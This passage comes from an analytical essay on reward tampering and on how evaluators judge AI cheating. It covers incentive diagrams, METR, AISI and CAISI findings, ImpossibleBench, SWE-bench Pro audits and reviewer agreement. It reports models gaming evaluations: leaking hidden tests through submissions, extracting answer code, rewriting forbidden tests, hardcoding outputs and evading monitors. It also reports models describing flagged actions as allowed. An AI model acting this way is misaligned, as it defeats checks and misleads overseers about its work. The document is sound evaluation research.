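Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent could choose its action's effect on some variable $X$ separately from all the action's other effects. It has an incentive to control $X$ if this choice would change its expected reward. In symbols, there is an action $d$ such that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

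$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid k] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid k].$$

Here $k$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U$ is the reward it maximises. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if $X$ took the value it has after action $d$ and everything else happened as it does under $\pi^*$.

Suppose the goal area already contains one diamond and one rock, with weights of +1 and −1, and the agent only has to decide whether to step on the rock tile. The best choice is to step on it, which makes both weights +1 and gives a reward of 2. If the rock weight were instead −1, its value when the agent stays off the tile, and nothing else changed, the reward would be 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the weight. The calculation uses only observed rewards, so the result would be the same if the diamond were a hexagonal one that the reward program counts.

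Even without numbers, a diagram can often rule out a tampering incentive, but it can't show that one exists. An incentive to control $X$ is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. In the tampering problem, the path runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state has no reason to tamper.

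This helps designers compare agents. One kind of agent judges its plans by its current weights, even if it expects them to change. If the agent considers that its future self will follow the new weights, it has a reason to keep the old ones. On the board with the user tile, it goes around the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current weights, it has no such reason and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

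The same analysis applies to an agent's world model. If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, a new model that stores those beliefs differently can reverse what the reward encourages. In their tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees this may have an incentive to preserve its model, which would prevent an ontology shift. The diagram shows this incentive even if no one has specified what the reward should be after the shift.

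### Who draws the diagram

An incentive definition needs no true reward, but the modeller has to choose the variables and arrows in the causal diagram. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers often assume a causal model without much justification, and show that the same diagram can support opposite conclusions.

*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system may push users towards extreme views, because the clicks of people with extreme views are easier to predict. The paper suggests rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a model of the user's original opinions. In the diagram of this design, no path leads from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

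Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the model learned from past users whose opinions changed as they read recommended posts, its predictions include the effect of changing people's minds. The system would then recommend different posts if people reacted differently to them, which suggests that it influences their opinions in a goal-directed way. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues had warned against using such predictions, but the diagram doesn't show whether designers have followed that advice.

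Kenton and colleagues suggest using experiments to find the right diagram. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse usually finds cheese on the right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left and the mouse learns this, it will go left, which shows that it was going right to get the cheese. A similar test would work for tampering. The experimenter would disconnect the weight tiles from the reward program and train the agent again. If the agent no longer steps on the tiles, it was stepping on them for their effect on the reward. A program that has stopped learning can't adapt, so the test has to include the process that trained it.

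The test assumes that experimenters know how to measure and change each variable. That is easy for a tile, but harder for "the feedback" once it includes ratings from both the user and the agent's copies. Disconnecting the user's ratings could give a different result from disconnecting the copies' ratings.

The choice of variables also matters when an agent destroys part of its reward process for some other reason. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), by Koen Holtman, describes an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can update its reward. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. A diagram shows this incentive to interfere if it has a variable for the metal, but not if it only has one for the signal.

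If the designers' conditions include a working terminal, the agent has violated them either way. A definition based on intention might not count this as tampering. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) holds that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it get reward, and cutting off the signal did not help this agent get reward. The paper distinguishes intentions, which concern why the agent chose its policy, from incentives, which concern whether controlling a variable would make a difference under optimal policies.

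### Rewards on sensor readings

A reward based only on the agent's sensor readings stays defined through any ontology shift. De Blanc notes that AIXI takes this approach by maximising the values in its reward channel.

Holtman, the reader who suggested this approach to Armstrong, gives a design rule in which the reward function uses only the sensor readings that the world model predicts. The model can be almost a black box, as long as designers can extract these predictions. The predictions must match the real readings for every state and action, including combinations the agent has never tried.

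Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the agent's computer, and the reward is that number. Holtman lists three ways for the agent to increase it. It can make more paperclips, alter the sensor or write a higher number directly into the computer's memory. He calls the last two tampering, but all three raise the reward, so the distinction depends on the designers wanting paperclips. If they instead define the true reward as the number in the computer, the gap between observed and true reward is always zero, even after the agent has rewritten the number. Defining it as the number of paperclips makes a gap possible again, but also brings back the question of whether a clip too small to hold paper counts.

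Holtman suggests discouraging tampering by capping the reward and placing alarms around the paperclip sensor and the computer. Let $B$ be the most that the agent could gain from tampering once the cap is in place. If each detected intrusion reduces its reward by $200B$, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection has an expected penalty of $2B$, which is more than the agent could gain. The alarms turn a condition, such as "nothing enters the area around the computer", into a sensor reading. Holtman acknowledges that an intelligent agent might find an easy way to fool the alarms that their designers had overlooked.

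De Blanc finds rewards defined on sensor readings unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, not the readings. A change of hardware can also leave such a reward undefined. If a new sensor reports the weight of the paperclips instead of their number, someone has to decide how the old reward applies to the new readings.

### What each definition needs

The copies that rate summaries show how the definitions differ.

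| Definition | What has to be determinate | Does the agent tamper by having copies rate its summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap than a baseline | The true reward, at least well enough to compare the two gaps | Depends on how good the summaries are |
| Broken conditions | The conditions, and what counts as the reward process | Depends on whether "the user" includes the copies |
| Action that isn't task-focused | The boundary between the state and the observation | Depends on whether the ratings are part of the state |
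| Incentive | The variables and arrows in the diagram | A path through the ratings allows an incentive but doesn't prove one |
| Adaptation | How to measure and change the relevant variable | Yes, if retraining without the copies' ratings stops it from making copies |
| Reward on readings | The sensors and their readings | No verdict, because a rating of 1 is simply a reward of 1 |

None of the definitions below the first row requires settling what every outcome is worth. Most still need settled concepts, but only for the reward process and its connections to the agent, which designers have some control over. For example, designers can accept ratings only from one device that the user operates herself, even though they can't make "happy" precise for every possible being. Asking her copies to use the device would then clearly break that condition.

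This works less well for the diamond machine's slanted report on carbon-14. The machine changes no code, and its makers do make the decision themselves. To count the report as tampering, they would need a condition such as "the machine gives us a fair account", and "fair" is as hard to apply to unforeseen cases as the words in the reward. A diagram doesn't help much, because the path from the report through the makers' decision to the reward is the same whether the report is slanted or complete.

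## How evaluators decide what counts as success in current AI systems

For an agent on a simulated board, a programmer writes down the true reward. Evaluators who report that a language model cheated on a task need a substitute for that reward, such as the task's written rules, a hidden set of tests or a reviewer's judgement. The figures they report can depend heavily on which substitute they choose.

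### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

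| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can give very different results depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators discard the four attempts and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and METR has few long tasks for estimating it. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

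METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the "expected evaluation constraints". It gives two flagrant examples. In one, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in the other it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The post describes no borderline cases and doesn't report how many attempts were hard to classify, so readers can't tell how much the 11.3-hour figure would change if METR used a stricter or looser definition.

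METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways to find suspicious runs, looking for unusually high scores and having a second model read the transcripts. Both raise many false alarms, so people review the flagged runs. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two real cases of reward hacking, but the score check missed two others and the second model missed one.

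METR (2025) had contractors and staff review 2,690 runs for a dataset of labelled transcripts. The labels record what a model attempted, which METR concedes "can sometimes be ambiguous or up to interpretation". METR also labels hardcoded answers separately from reward hacking, because some users of the data may consider them less serious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counts hardcoded test answers as reward hacking. A run with hardcoded answers could therefore raise the reported rate of reward hacking in *EvilGenie* but not in METR's study.

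### Rules that evaluators had to rewrite

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and takes a shortcut that the task wasn't meant to permit or shouldn't permit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. When AISI asked the models about the actions it had flagged, they often described them as allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding.

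Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found flaws in some of its own rules. In the CVE-Bench benchmark, a model has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the old instructions banned looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. The instructions also didn't say that the model had to use that vulnerability, so it could cause the required outcome with a generic attack that crashes the server.

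CAISI listed such crashes as cheating because they don't fulfil the "spirit" of the task. If success is judged by the written instructions, a crash that caused the required outcome was a success and the gap between observed and true reward is 0, whereas judging by the spirit of the task makes the true reward 0 and the gap 1. The new rules allow models to download the source code, but an attack by any other route counts as a failure.

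CAISI found unclear rules by having several language models review the same transcripts and checking where they disagreed. This is a practical example of people deciding cases as they arise. CAISI made the decisions itself, using logs of the disputed behaviour, so the models being tested had less chance to influence those decisions than the diamond machine had with its slanted report.

### Tests that contradict the task

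In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) try to avoid judging each run. They take programming tasks that have a written specification and tests for the finished code, change the tests to contradict the specification, and instruct the agent to put the specification first. Any run that passes the tests should therefore have violated the specification.

For example, one task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the numbers divisible by 3 are 12, 15 and 18. Only 12 and 18 have one even and one odd digit, so the right answer is 2, but a "one-off" change makes the test require 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer to the same question.

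Some agents passed by rewriting the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value needed to pass, or that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second. GPT-5 once returned an object that compared as equal to any string.

On SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On LiveCodeBench's short contest problems, it passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

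GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting contest problems also depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, with no indication of which took priority. This contradiction can't fully explain the high pass rates, because GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still passed more than 85% of the time after the instruction to pass the tests was removed. The strictest prompt, which instructed the models to stop and explain any flawed test, lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

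A language model wrote the changed tests, so Zhong and colleagues checked the ones for the SWE-bench tasks. They ran each changed test on the original solution and on the untouched code, and removed it if either passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They didn't check the tests for the contest problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

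The check shows that one accepted solution fails the changed test, but a specification may allow other solutions, which could pass. One of the paper's examples might have such a solution. The task is to correct an error message so that it names a missing attribute, "random_attr", instead of the property that tried to use it, "prop". The changed tests require the message to match both names, so "random_attr is missing, and prop needs it" would pass. Whether that message breaks the specification depends on whether the specification forbids any mention of "prop" or only forbids reporting it as the missing attribute. The digit-counting task doesn't have this problem, because the answer can't be both 2 and 3.

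Another objection, from Gabor and colleagues, is that many of the reported cheats correct a wrong test. They consider this arguably desirable, even though the agent was told to leave the tests alone. ImpossibleBench gets a clear verdict by ranking the specification above the tests, so the verdict depends on whether that ranking is right.

A known answer is still useful for testing automatic monitors. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude caught 86–89% of the cheating on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case the monitor missed, the agent was supposed to make a program use new option names in place of outdated ones. It let the outdated name take priority, as the changed test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misread the task.

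### Tests that were wrong by accident

Other benchmarks contain unintended contradictions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

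An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The remaining 445 tasks got neither review, so the audit would have missed any faults in them.

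The faults push the gap in different directions:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it lacks a detail the prompt never mentioned | Negative |
| Underspecified prompt | Code fails a hidden requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Negative |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Positive |
| Misleading prompt | Code that follows the prompt fails | Depends on whether the prompt or the tests express what the designers wanted |

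The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks in the whole benchmark, and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. It may have passed some because their tests were weak, and others because it guessed an unstated requirement or saw the original solution during training, but evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

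OpenAI's reviewers also had to decide whether tasks that looked unclear really were. The investigating agents could often resolve an ambiguity by reading nearby code and the project's conventions, and so learn a true reward that had been unknown. When nothing in the project settled the requirement, they called the prompt underspecified. The faults the engineers and agents chose overlapped in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which were the issue engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and agents chose most often for 4.1%.

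### How far reviewers agree

Several 2026 studies measure whether reviewers give the same verdict on a run. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had three software engineers label artificially generated coding sessions. In *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labelled 305 runs without seeing the study's existing labels. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) compared two language models as judges of 1,258 runs on data-analysis tasks.

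Raw agreement can look high simply because one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Study | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
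| Deshpande and colleagues | Does the run contain a reward hack? | Not given | 0.776 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Which type of hack? | Not given | 0.82 |
| *hacktrace* | Did the run use a shortcut? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *hacktrace* | Which exact category? | 78.5% | Not given |
| Prasad and colleagues, all tasks | Is the run reward hacking? | 93.6% | 0.872 |
| Prasad and colleagues, task with random labels | Is the run reward hacking? | 86.4% | 0.52 |

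In the last row, the agent has to predict labels that the experimenters assigned by tossing a fair coin, so it can't expect to score above 50% without cheating. One judge classified 11.7% of these runs as reward hacking and the other 21.0%. Judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree 72% of the time, so the judges' 86.4% agreement is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

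Prasad and colleagues kept a hidden set of data on which the planted shortcuts don't work. Both judges could see how each solution scored on it, so they knew roughly how much the public score overstated the real one. They still disagreed about how large a gap counts as cheating rather than noise. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs, most of which were chosen because they were difficult.

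Evaluators often disagree about whether editing a test file counts as a shortcut. Such edits account for five of the nine disagreements in *hacktrace*, where the annotator didn't count them as shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues found nine contest problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. They admit that one could reasonably call it benign to "fix" such a test to accept every correct answer. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in four of these nine problems but in only one of the other 145. In another disputed case, a program calculated the right number and then used hardcoded values to print it with exactly the decimal places the test required. An AI judge called this reward hacking, but Gabor and colleagues did not.

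High agreement can also come from a study's design. Reviewers who follow the same written guidelines will agree on any case the guidelines clearly cover, even if the guidelines are wrong about it. Deshpande and colleagues also dropped the roughly 19% of samples that their reviewers rejected. The rejection rate was higher in subjective categories, so the final dataset probably contains fewer doubtful cases than ordinary use would. For cases the guidelines don't cover, a ranking may be more reliable than a label. The AI judges in *Incident-Arena* (2026) agreed more on which runs were more suspicious than on how to categorize them.

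### What a test of an ontology shift would need

People largely understand these situations. They know what a crashed server is, what the edited test used to require and why the digits matter, but they disagree about which standard applies to the task. This is good evidence that success criteria are often disputed or incomplete, even in software, where they are unusually easy to write down. It isn't evidence of an ontology shift in an agent, because none of the studies examines an agent's world model before and after a change. CoinRun and HappyFaces aren't evidence of one either, since their designers always knew the right answer.

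A direct test could use a simulated version of the diamond machine. During training, the agent earns reward for diamonds from one mine, all of them ordinary. A second mine then opens. Its stones look identical but slowly decay, which only a special instrument can detect. The agent gets no reward after the second mine opens, so it can't learn from further reward which stones count.

| Group | Special instrument | What the group controls for |
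|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives after reward training | The change in the model itself |
| 2 | Never | Unfamiliar stones and an unfamiliar mine |
| 3 | Present from the start | Knowing about the decay without a later change in the model |

If group 1 chose between the mines differently from both other groups, the change in its model would be the likely cause. The experimenters would also have to show that the model had changed. They could check that the agent now predicts the decay, look for a new internal variable that tracks it, and alter that variable to see whether the agent's choice changes.

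Evaluators would need to write down two true rewards in advance, one that counts the decaying stones and one that doesn't, and report the gap on each. They should also confirm that the goal is open, which they could do by giving the people who wrote it the full facts in different orders and seeing whether their answers still differ. If everyone agreed, the experiment would only test whether the agent had found a settled reward.

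This design tests refinement. To test replacement, the experimenters would give the agent a new model, trained separately on raw sensor data, and check that the model had no variable for the old kind "diamond". They could then compare methods of reconnecting the goal to the new model, such as de Blanc's map or a search for a matching description.

Large language models are hard to use in either test because their training data already covers isotopes and most other distinctions that people have drawn. Experimenters would have to invent a domain with its own hidden structure, or train a smaller model on text with the distinction removed.
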